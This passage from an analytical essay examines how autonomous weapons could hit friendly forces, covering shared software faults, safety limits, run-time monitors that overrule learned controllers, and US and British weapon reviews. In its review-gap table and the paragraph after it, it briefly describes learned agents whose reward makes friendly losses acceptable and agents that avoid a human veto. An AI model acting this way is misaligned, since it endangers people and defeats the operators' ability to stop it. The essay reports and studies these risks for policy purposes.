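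The two arguments are compatible on warnings, but they conflict if a machine shoots fewer friendly troops than soldiers do in some kind of ground combat. Lewis's standard could then permit the machine to decide whether to shoot, while Ramos would still want a person to decide.

Ramos's argument about judgement seems stronger for civilians than for friendly troops. Deciding whether someone crouching by a road is planting a bomb means judging their intentions. Whether Rangers occupy a ridge is a question of fact, and software with up-to-date position reports might answer it faster than a tired platoon leader. If those reports are missing or wrong, a soldier who recognises a voice on the radio may do better.

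Lewis's case also has a gap. Lewis cites air defence against certain targets as one setting where machines can already tell targets apart by their movement, but the Tornado was shot down partly because its movement matched a missile's. Neither author gives error rates for people and machines in the same conditions, so their evidence can't settle the disagreement.

### What a fair comparison would need

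Researchers would need to know both the number of accidents and how often people and machines met friendly forces and could have fired on them, since five mistakes in 100 encounters are far worse than five in 100,000.

Soldiers and autonomous weapons would also have to face similar encounters. If commanders use autonomous weapons over open water and send soldiers into crowded towns, the machines will have a better record even if they are worse at identifying targets. They would need the same information and rules of engagement as the soldiers. Researchers would also have to count missed enemies and the losses those enemies caused, because a weapon can avoid hitting friendly forces by never firing.

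Many accidents can't be attributed to a person or a machine alone. In the Patriot shootdowns, a computer produced the wrong label and people acted on it. Investigators would need separate records of what the system recommended, what the operator could see, what the operator decided and who was really there. With those records, they could compare people alone, people with a machine's advice, machines with a supervisor and machines alone. Testing people and machines separately wouldn't be enough, because a machine's help can affect how well people perform. The robot's advice made people less accurate in the drone experiments, while Hollands found that a target detector improved people's performance.

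The comparison would also need a great many encounters. Suppose people fire on a friend in one encounter in 1,000 and a machine in one in 2,000. By a standard formula, the number needed for each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, is about:

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and the answer is about 47,000 encounters each. Combat records are unlikely to provide that many because they seldom include cases where someone correctly held fire. Simulators could, and they would record exactly where everyone was, but the fear and exhaustion of a platoon that has been fighting for 20 hours are hard to simulate.

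## How one error repeats, and the limits that contain it

Autonomous weapons could be more dangerous to their own side than people are, even if both attacked friendly forces equally often, because a single software fault can cause many mistaken attacks before anyone stops it. Scharre made this argument in 2016, comparing autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones.

### How far one fault can run

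Scharre separates the chance of a failure from the damage a faulty weapon can do before someone corrects or disables it, or it runs out of ammunition. That damage depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed of attack and range, and on how long people take to intervene.

Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that share a fault that makes them treat a friendly radar as hostile. The HARM is a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit a friendly radar only if one comes into its view in that time, and the crew can choose not to fire more. The Harpy can search for over two and a half hours, about 33 times as long, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar, but it can attack only once because the attack destroys it.

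The other two were hypothetical drones that could return to base. If a person had to approve every shot, the danger would be about the same as with the HARM. Without that approval, a drone might fly for 8 to 24 hours and attack one friendly radar after another until it ran out of missiles.

Human approval didn't prevent a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado in 2003, as Scharre acknowledges. But afterwards people could put the Patriot batteries on standby, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot could have gone on to shoot down other jets whose transponders weren't transmitting.

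The number of wrong attacks caused by one fault is roughly:

wrong attacks = n × s × (the smaller of m and a × t)

Here n is the number of weapons in use, s is the share that encounter the situation that triggers the fault, m is the number of shots each carries, a is the number of attacks each makes per minute, and t is the number of minutes until someone stops them.

### The same mistake in 50 weapons

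If a drone operator mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, fires once and stops after hearing a protest over the radio, the mistake causes one wrong attack. The loss of the F-16 on 4 December 2026 seems to have resulted from a single error of this sort.

Suppose 50 autonomous drones run the same software, which mistakes friendly trucks with newly fitted anti-drone cages for enemy vehicles. Each drone meets and attacks one of these trucks every ten minutes, and commanders need 20 minutes to notice the fault and stop the drones. The drones would make 100 wrong attacks, two each. Stopping them in ten minutes would halve that number. If commanders still took 20 minutes but only one drone in ten met caged trucks, there would be ten wrong attacks.

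Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake. That seems right, but smaller groups do share errors. The Ranger teams in Afghanistan all reported the same false enemy movement. One person can also repeat a mistake. If the reports are correct, the Kuwaiti pilot did so by firing three missiles at three American F-15Es.

Software faults have already disabled whole groups of machines. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running software from Anduril. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them ashore the next morning. OECD's *AI Weapons Malfunctions and Escalation Risks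 at Anduril* (2026) also lists boat shutdowns among the company's reported malfunctions. Neither fault made a weapon fire, so these cases support Scharre's point about shared faults but don't show how likely mass friendly fire is.

### Why average error rates hide the difference

Imagine two forces that each make 100 attacks a day. The first has 50 crews who make mistakes independently, in one attack out of 1,000. The second has 50 drones that share one fault. On one day in 1,000, a combination of conditions triggers the fault, and all 100 attacks hit friendly forces.

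| | 50 independent crews | 50 drones with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack on a given day | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of five or more on a given day | about 1 in 14 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial finds none | 5% | 97% |

Both forces have the same average error rate, but the crews make mistakes one or two at a time, while the drones make all of theirs at once. The drones would also look much safer in a trial. Thirty days without a wrong attack would give testers 3,000 correct attacks, but only 30 chances to meet the conditions that trigger the fault. By the rule of thumb used earlier, they could conclude only that the fault probably appears on fewer than one day in ten. More attacks under the same conditions would add little, so testers need to vary the conditions.

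### Correcting a fault everywhere

The main reply is that engineers can correct a software fault in every weapon, whereas commanders have to retrain people one by one. If engineers fix the drones after their first bad day, the drones stop making that mistake. The crews, who average one wrong attack every ten days, make 100 more over the next 1,000 days. The drones could therefore be safer in a long war, even after a disastrous start.

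This requires someone to notice the fault, find its cause and get the correction to every weapon. No software update can make a friendly T-72 tank look different from an enemy one. Correcting one fault may leave others in place. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

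The Patriot shootdowns show how a second fault can make the remedy for the first fail. In Scharre's account, the standby order issued after the loss of the Tornado was meant to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, an operator responded to a false missile track by switching a battery from standby to ready, without knowing or remembering that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired, and the missile hit the F/A-18. In Central Command's account, a command centre ordered the launch, so the exact sequence remains uncertain. The Army later corrected the faults in the system and in its operators' training.

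Being able to correct every weapon helps most when the first failure is small. An armed force could update five drones and watch them before updating the other 45. It can also set limits on what a weapon may do that hold even if the recogniser or the learned policy is wrong.

### Limits that work without a signal

A minimum arming distance keeps a warhead from exploding until the weapon has travelled a set distance. It protects the launching crew if the weapon fails early or attacks something beside them. A timer or a count of propeller turns can measure the distance, so jamming has no effect. But a count of propeller turns doesn't track the weapon's position, so a torpedo that circles back, as the Tang's did, may have travelled far enough to arm by the time it returns. Measuring the distance from the launch point would prevent this, but the weapon would then have to track its own position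 and the launcher's movements. Neither method protects friendly troops further away.

An ammunition cap limits how often a weapon can repeat a wrong attack, whatever the cause, though it can't prevent the first one. The crew sets the cap by how many shots it loads, so jamming can't change it. But the cap applies to each weapon separately, so 50 drones with one shot each could still make 50 wrong attacks. Launching them five at a time and checking the results before the next launch would reduce that to five, provided someone can see what the first five hit. An old image of the area could make the first attacks look successful. Launching in groups also slows the attack, and means fewer enemies are hit if the drones are working properly.

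A time limit ends the search before friendly troops are likely to arrive, so the weapon might meet fewer friendly units. It needs only a clock inside the weapon. It fails if commanders based the limit on an old plan and friendly troops advance early.

### Permitted areas and no-fire zones

Restricting a weapon to a permitted area prevents attacks outside it, whether the error comes from a misread image, a broad target description or a badly trained agent. This limit depends on the weapon locating itself correctly, so false satellite signals can shift the boundary it enforces. The limit also doesn't protect friendly units inside the area.

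A small search area reduces that danger, but a weapon with old information about the enemy has to search a larger one. CNAS describes the TASM, an American anti-ship missile that had to search everywhere the target ship could have gone since launch. Another weapon, the LOCAAS, could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It passed its tests but never entered service. Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially when searching larger areas or for longer.

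No-fire zones protect friendly units inside the permitted area by blocking any attack near their reported positions. They can work even if the recogniser labels a friendly tank as hostile. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically creates such a zone around friendly aircraft. An operator also checks for friendly aircraft before authorising each shot.

Like the safe distance around an area attack, a no-fire zone around a vehicle has to grow as the vehicle's last position report gets older, or the vehicle can drive out of the zone and lose its protection. Suppose the zone starts with a margin of 100 metres and the vehicle can drive at 10 metres a second. After 30 seconds without a report, the zone needs a radius of 400 metres and covers half a square kilometre. After ten minutes, it needs a radius of 6.1 kilometres and covers 117 square kilometres.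 One vehicle that has stopped reporting near the middle of the LOCAAS's search area could block almost three quarters of that area.

Jamming can stop the reports from reaching the weapon, and an enemy that can send false ones might create a no-fire zone around its own vehicles. The software also has to distinguish "no friendly unit is there" from "no report has arrived". *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for surveillance drones. When communications fail, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of giving a silent all-clear. A weapon could likewise hold fire when the answer is unknown.

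The Army monitoring software described by Wilkins and colleagues shows that position reports can produce useful warnings. It alerted a person when events threatened the plan or members of the team, and could also warn about communications problems. Military experts judged fewer than 10 percent of its alerts unwanted, but that figure doesn't measure how many threats the software missed. Because the software didn't block any shots, it is only indirect evidence that no-fire zones would prevent friendly fire.

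### A second sensor

Requiring a second sensor to agree can prevent an attack caused by one misleading image. For example, radar might show that a shape the camera labels a tank is only a painted sheet. As in the air-defence case, this works well only if the two sensors fail for different reasons.

If an enemy jams the radar, the weapon must either hold fire or go back to using the camera alone. Holding fire preserves the protection, but lets the enemy disable the weapon by jamming one sensor. Delay is also a problem, because a radar reading that is 20 seconds old may describe a vehicle that has since driven away, while the camera shows another one.

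Several limits may also depend on the same equipment. Scharre cites the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the main power and the resulting tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. In a drone, the permitted area and the no-fire zones may both rely on one satellite receiver. A single false signal could then defeat both, even though they would be listed as separate protections.

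### The abort link

An abort link lets a person stop an attack after launch, whatever caused the mistake. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew over Serbia launched a bomb that one crew member steered using video from its nose. In an account Scharre quotes, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the bomb into an empty field, and the same action could save a friendly vehicle.

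The crew had a live picture, a working radio link and somewhere safe to send the bomb. Jamming could have blocked the picture or the steering commands. A two-second delay in the video would have left one second to act instead of three. A cable is much harder to jam than a radio link, and people aboard a ship or on a base can also physically disable a faulty weapon beside them.

CNAS argues against requiring an abort option for every weapon. One American bomb releases 40 small warheads that each choose a vehicle and attack within seconds, so supervising them individually would take 40 operators. A strict rule might also lead commanders to use unguided weapons that cause more unintended damage. The argument is good for warheads that search a small area for a few seconds, but much weaker for a drone that searches for hours, because friendly units have more time to move into its path and people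 have more time to send a warning.

### Why a weapon without a link can't be recalled

Armies build drones that work without a radio link because jamming would otherwise stop them. Once such a drone is in the air, nobody can recall or redirect it if friendly troops enter the area or its software turns out to have a fault. The limits set before launch therefore have to protect those troops. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently could not be recalled either.

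Weapons that cannot be recalled can accumulate quickly. If a unit launches one drone a minute and each searches for 30 minutes, about 30 may be in the air when someone discovers a fault. The unit can stop launching more, but those 30 will continue searching.

Adding a receiver doesn't fully solve the problem, because designers must still decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless it receives an abort order, jamming can block the order and the attack will go ahead. Designers could instead let it attack only while it receives a permission signal, but then jamming would disable it, which is what they wanted to avoid.

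Scharre describes three possible rules for a vehicle that loses contact:

| Rule | What the vehicle may attack without a link | Danger to friendly forces |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that people approved beforehand | A friend may have moved close to an approved target |
| Fail-dangerous | Approved targets, and anything it needs to fight in self-defence | It may mistake a friend's approach or radar for an attack |
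| Fail-deadly | Any new target it finds | Any identification error can lead to an attack |

Cutting the link on purpose could also make a weapon harder to hack, but Scharre thinks the drawbacks usually outweigh this benefit, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and people lose the ability to regain control. Scharre prefers short-range, jam-resistant links to people in nearby vehicles, though this puts those people closer to the fighting.

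### A simple program that can overrule a learned one

Run-time assurance uses a simple program to check a more complicated one while it runs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains the basic design, called Simplex. A high-performance controller normally runs the vehicle, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when safety is at risk. Constrained training, by contrast, is meant to make the agent safer before use.

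Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a program on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The program repeatedly predicted what would happen if it took over and made a level 180-degree turn. If the turn would keep the aircraft well within its limits, the pilot had almost full control. As the margin shrank, the program mixed in more of its own commands:

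command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × h)

Here h is the predicted safety margin and β controls how sharply the program intervenes. If β is 1, the program contributes 5 percent of the command at a margin of 3 and half at a margin of 0.7. At a margin of zero, it contributes the whole command.

A human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The program kept the aircraft inside its permitted area and, in the altitude test, between about 5,700 and 6,900 metres. The force on the aircraft slightly exceeded the 4 g limit because the real controls responded in more complex ways than those in the program's model. The researchers counted all 14 tests as successes.

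This is good evidence that a checker can enforce area and altitude limits on a fast aircraft. The program works the same way whether a person or an AI gives the commands, though an AI might find dangerous manoeuvres that the pilot didn't try. The model ignores wind, and the paper leaves avoiding other aircraft for future work. The tests also didn't involve firing. A program can take over steering gradually, but it has to either allow or block each shot, and predict where friendly forces will be when the missile arrives.

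Bad position data can make the check useless. Zongo and Wei (2026) found this in simulations of delivery drones, reported in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. A learned program changed each drone's speed to keep it at least 100 metres from the others. The researchers fed the program false positions, off by up to 60 metres in each direction and chosen to make dangerous encounters look safe. They compared two checkers that each estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data.

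One checker overrode the learned program's commands when they failed a safety test that looked one second ahead, but it produced no measurable improvement. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every command when the data were only slightly wrong, yet the drones were no safer. Zongo and Wei think it disrupted sequences of speed changes that the learned program had planned over a longer period.

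The other checker gave the learned program the worst-case positions and let it choose how to respond. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per run, but with accurate data they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Each setting had 100 runs, so the rise was from about two near-collisions to eight, and part of it could be chance. The checker also gave little protection when it was set for much smaller errors than the real ones, and a crew under jamming may not know how wrong its data are.

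Correcting the inputs worked because the delivery drones had learned to avoid collisions. It wouldn't help with an agent like the port battery's, which fired even though it had correctly labelled the helicopter as a friend, so a checker would have to block that shot.

Overriding a controller also requires a safe alternative. Stopping is the obvious choice for a boat, and it isn't always safe. The Japan Times (2025) reports that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test in July 2025, and another hit it while officials were trying to fix the software. A missile can't stop, so its fallback may be to dive into empty ground, but after several minutes without a position report, nobody may know which ground is empty.

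## How military reviews test and approve autonomous weapons

Built-in limits protect friendly troops only if they work, so someone has to test them before a weapon reaches a unit. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of check in the United States. Lawyers decide whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Testers measure what it can and can't do. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials also decide whether the design meets Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines the levels of autonomy.

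The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order another update within 90 days. Searches up to early December found no published revision, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what a weapon has to pass.

### What the directive counts as a failure

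The Department of Defense text uses the broader term "unintended engagement" rather than naming friendly fire. The term includes attacks on unintended targets and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The term "unintended engagement" clearly covers a battery firing on a friendly helicopter that it misidentifies as a drone. The case is less clear if the battery has detected the helicopter in the way and fires at a missile anyway. The loss might then count as collateral damage, and whether it was an unintended engagement would depend on how much loss the commander was willing to accept.

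The definition of failure is equally broad and includes human error, confusing displays, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and situations that nobody anticipated. Developers must minimise such failures. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it doesn't mean never engaging a target.

That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. It leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. Two programs could therefore comply with the directive and still accept very different risks to friendly troops, just as two designers can choose different penalties for a friendly kill.

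### What testers must do

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. When engineers change the software later, testers check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

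The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't get instructions, so it would have to stop by itself.

The armed services run most of these tests. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sets standards, approves the operational test plans of major programs and judges the results. Its independence matters because a program office that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want it approved. In the 2013 trial of coded transponders described earlier, DOT&E reported the faults in Patriot and Aegis.

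### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

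At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. The design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the way it selects targets must account for risks to anything that isn't a target. Someone could ask at this stage whether a description of enemy missiles also fits a friendly jet coming in to land.

The second review requires proof that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators have been trained on its limits, and that someone is watching for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures. Engineers must also have shown that they can correct unexpected behaviour quickly.

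A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Officials have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as a substantial difference. For example, they might treat retraining a recogniser on pictures of snow as routine maintenance or as a new algorithm for a new environment.

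Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report as saying that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as still disclosing little in 2026. Reviews may have stopped bad designs early, or hardly any may have taken place.

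The 2023 revision didn't make approval much harder. Breaking Defense reports that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but set no major new limits on development.

### Would a Patriot battery need a review?

A Patriot defending an air base would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select equipment and not people as targets. It doesn't exclude crewed aircraft from that equipment. A Patriot in automatic mode fits this description well. In manual mode it would count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt.

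A battery advancing with an army, as some did in 2003, fits the exemption's wording less clearly. The shootdowns show that weapons in the exempt class can kill friendly pilots, but they happened nine years before the first directive, so they aren't evidence that its reviews failed.

The exemption is reasonable because crews under missile attack have little time. Still, the Patriot's experience is a reason for additional review when these weapons operate among many friendly aircraft. A reviewer who asked about risks to non-targets in 2002 might have noticed that the criteria for identifying missiles were very broad, or that the return route did not account for the batteries.

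Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. Before development and again before fielding, officials must record why the exemption applies. Without specific approval, field commanders can't use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. This rule would stop a commander from removing the human approval step from a drone like the Altius on their own authority.

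The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The last group probably includes some jammers, which can disable friendly drones. The directive doesn't cover mines, so its testing rules and reviews wouldn't apply to a new CAPTOR mine.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews in cases of urgent military need if any of the officials who conduct them requests it. The waiver does not cover the testing rules. The text sets no time limit on it, and nobody has to publish it.

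### Where each failure fits

The directive addresses nearly every way that a weapon could attack its own side, though often in general terms.

| How friendly forces get hit | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's transponder or position report fails | Testing in realistic conditions; clear feedback on the weapon's own status | Whether tests must include friends who send no signal |
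| A camera mistakes a friendly vehicle for a target | Tests of robustness; monitoring for changed conditions | The highest acceptable false alarm rate for friends |
| The target description also fits friends | A check, before development, on risks to non-targets | The same check for exempt air defences |
| Training makes a friendly loss worth the price | A search for unexpected behaviour | Whether reviewers see the reward function |
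| A learned agent avoids a veto | The ability to disengage or deactivate the system | Tests that give the agent a way to avoid the veto |
| A supervisor accepts a wrong label | Understandable displays; training on limits | How often supervisors must catch errors |
| One fault affects many weapons | Limits on the consequences of failure; quick reprogramming | How many weapons may fly before someone checks the first results |

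The most serious gap in reviews of learning systems may be the reward function. A search for unexpected behaviour might miss an agent that puts friendly forces at risk because its reward encourages it to. The Swiss researchers could see this trade-off because they counted friendly kills. A review board would need the same count, along with the penalty for friendly kills used in training.

Another gap is that the directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, so a program that only recommends targets might be exempt. Just Security notes that it is unclear whether the directive covers planning agents, which could propose and test a series of actions for a commander without firing anything. If such an agent puts a friendly unit on a target list, testing the missile won't prevent it from hitting that unit.

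The second review also doesn't cover experiments, because the directive defines fielding as operational use, as distinct from tests and exercises. This makes sense because the review requires evidence from testing, so testing has to come first. But soldiers also take part in exercises, so range safety rules have to protect them.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a weapon goes through many trials without once attacking a friend. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is:

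(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers look for the highest error rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, the rule of thumb used for the air-defence and drone examples. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials.

A single wrong attack makes the requirement much larger.

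| Wrong attacks in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Testers can't remove the one wrong attack from the count after fixing the fault that caused it, because the corrected weapon differs from the one they tested.

Weapons that meet the standard can also fail this kind of test. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a weapon that is far better than the standard or the money for a longer test.

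The 2013 transponder trial included 272 flights in two weeks. At that pace, 3,000 flights would take about five months. Simulations can run thousands of battles overnight, but they only show how the weapon behaves under the conditions their designers modelled. If nobody modelled anti-drone cages, even a million simulated battles without an error would not show how the weapon responds to trucks fitted with them.

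The trials must also resemble real combat. Suppose that testers run 3,000 trials without an error, but only 300 of them put friends and enemies close together. Those 300 show only that the error rate in close fighting is below 1 percent. If close fighting makes up 60 percent of the weapon's real engagements, its overall error rate could be as high as 6 in 1,000, although the full test appeared to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

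The 3/n rule assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of conditions as the test, but an enemy looks for conditions that the testers missed. An opponent who has captured a drone can study which markings or signals confuse it and produce them on purpose. The directive therefore has good reason to require tests against adaptive adversaries, but the results can't be converted into an error rate that covers every future trick.

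### What retraining does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, the results of 3,000 clean trials apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining changes the numbers inside a recogniser or an agent, and Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the data can alter behaviour in important ways that are hard to interpret. They add that testing a model can take longer than a company needs to produce the next one.

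If engineers retrained a drone every week and testers flew it at the pace of the 2013 trial, each version would get about 136 flights. Even if none of those flights had an error, testers could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1 in 45.

Testers can reuse some of the old evidence by running the new recogniser on recordings from earlier trials, which takes hours instead of months. This works only if developers haven't trained the software on those recordings, since it may have learned those particular cases. It works badly for an agent that chooses its own actions, because a different action early in the battle would have changed what the recording shows afterwards.

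Refusing to retrain is also risky. Maven's recognition scores collapsed in the Ukrainian snow and began to recover only after retraining with new pictures. In new terrain, a weapon with an old, thoroughly tested model could be more dangerous to its own side than one with a new, lightly tested model. So it seems better to approve an update procedure, with a fixed set of private test cases and a small first release, than to approve one version and forbid changes. The directive's rules on rapid reprogramming and later testing would allow this, but they don't specify how much new evidence an update needs.

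Wood and Hamilton propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice when a company wants it, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser who has flown helicopters might have warned the designers of the port battery that transponders break. But advisers who depend on a company's goodwill may become less willing to criticise it, so an independent test at the end would still be necessary. Their advice also would not reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a low error rate.

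### Whether legal reviews protect a side's own troops

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has conducted legal weapons reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

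These reviews hardly cover friendly fire. The law of war protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it bans weapons that cause needless suffering or that forces can't aim at a military target. No rule in the protocol specifically prohibits a state from hitting its own fighting troops by mistake. Some lawyers argue that the rules on humane treatment also protect a side's own soldiers from abuse, but that argument doesn't cover targeting errors.

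The review gives friendly forces some indirect protection. A weapon too erratic to aim would fail, which would make friendly forces and civilians safer. But a target-recognition system that never confused a tank with a bus might pass easily even if it couldn't tell a friendly T-72 from an enemy one.

Safety rules and national law protect a military's own soldiers more than Article 36 reviews do. The US directive requires developers to follow a military standard on system safety, and its definition of weapon safety rules covers unintended death, injury and loss of equipment. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a soldier's widow and two survivors could pursue a negligence claim after one British tank fired on another in Iraq. They argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided identification equipment and better recognition training, issues that an Article 36 review might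 never have raised.

Britain is a party to the protocol and conducts Article 36 reviews. It also has a policy for military AI, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The policy covers AI across defence, including software that only advises people, so it should apply to a program that recommends targets but falls outside the American directive. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks and covers a system from design to retirement. The ethical principles behind it explicitly include the ministry's own personnel among the people AI may affect.

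The American directive is more specific about weapons. It defines levels of autonomy, names the officials who must approve a system and lists what they have to verify. The British policy gives program managers a broader duty to consider harm, but a less clear list of approvals to obtain. Neither policy sets a maximum rate of friendly-fire errors.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The changes began in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged the military in a memo to become an "AI-first" force (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). On 9 January, he also told the department to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

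Trump's June memorandum set a 3 September deadline for the rewrite. The new directive must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and respects the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

The White House text still provides for testing. It requires systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A target-recognition system needs much the same ability when the terrain changes. The text also orders standard methods for testing national security AI and a plan for a test range, if Congress provides the money. How much protection remains depends on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

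Three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say whether the new rules keep both senior reviews or close the gap for air defences.

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, within a week of the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire on US servicemembers from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets (Gallego, 2026). The 2023 text does not cover software that recommends targets.

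Gallego also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians, so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to US forces. Ordinary accident statistics would miss this danger. Such an attack would benefit the enemy far more than the direct damage suggests, so the enemy would have a reason to search for rare faults. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported in the week after the letter that none had arrived.

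The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the existing review process into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would also require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses.

The last two provisions could help a great deal with friendly fire, because they would give investigators the records to tell one kind of fault from another. The near misses would include radar locks on friendly jets, like those of 2003. The supervision requirement would be harder to meet and, taken literally, could rule out a drone that works without a radio link.

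The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, mainly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves it more freedom. Over the summer, Liang was unsure whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

Congress would give the testing office more work while the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The services would still run their own trials, so the number of trials wouldn't necessarily fall by as much. But there would be fewer independent staff to notice that a test plan left out a condition, or to ask why a program had tested only in good weather.

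A better directive would do little for programs that don't follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

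### The cost of waiting

Delays can also lead to the deaths of friendly soldiers. When the drone hit Tower 22, the base still lacked the air defences its personnel had requested. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it, and that the rules have to account for what adversaries are doing.

The pressure is strongest in defence against drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In a memo of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent reports that the memo dropped an earlier line about a lawyer helping to coordinate fielding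 reviews (2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews still continue by another route.

Recording the harm caused by delay is a good idea, but officials would also need to record the harm caused by haste. If refusing a request leads to a report and approving a bad one doesn't, officials have a clear incentive to approve. The laser that shot down a US border agency's drone in February was also a counter-drone weapon, and waiting a little longer to make a telephone call could have saved the drone.

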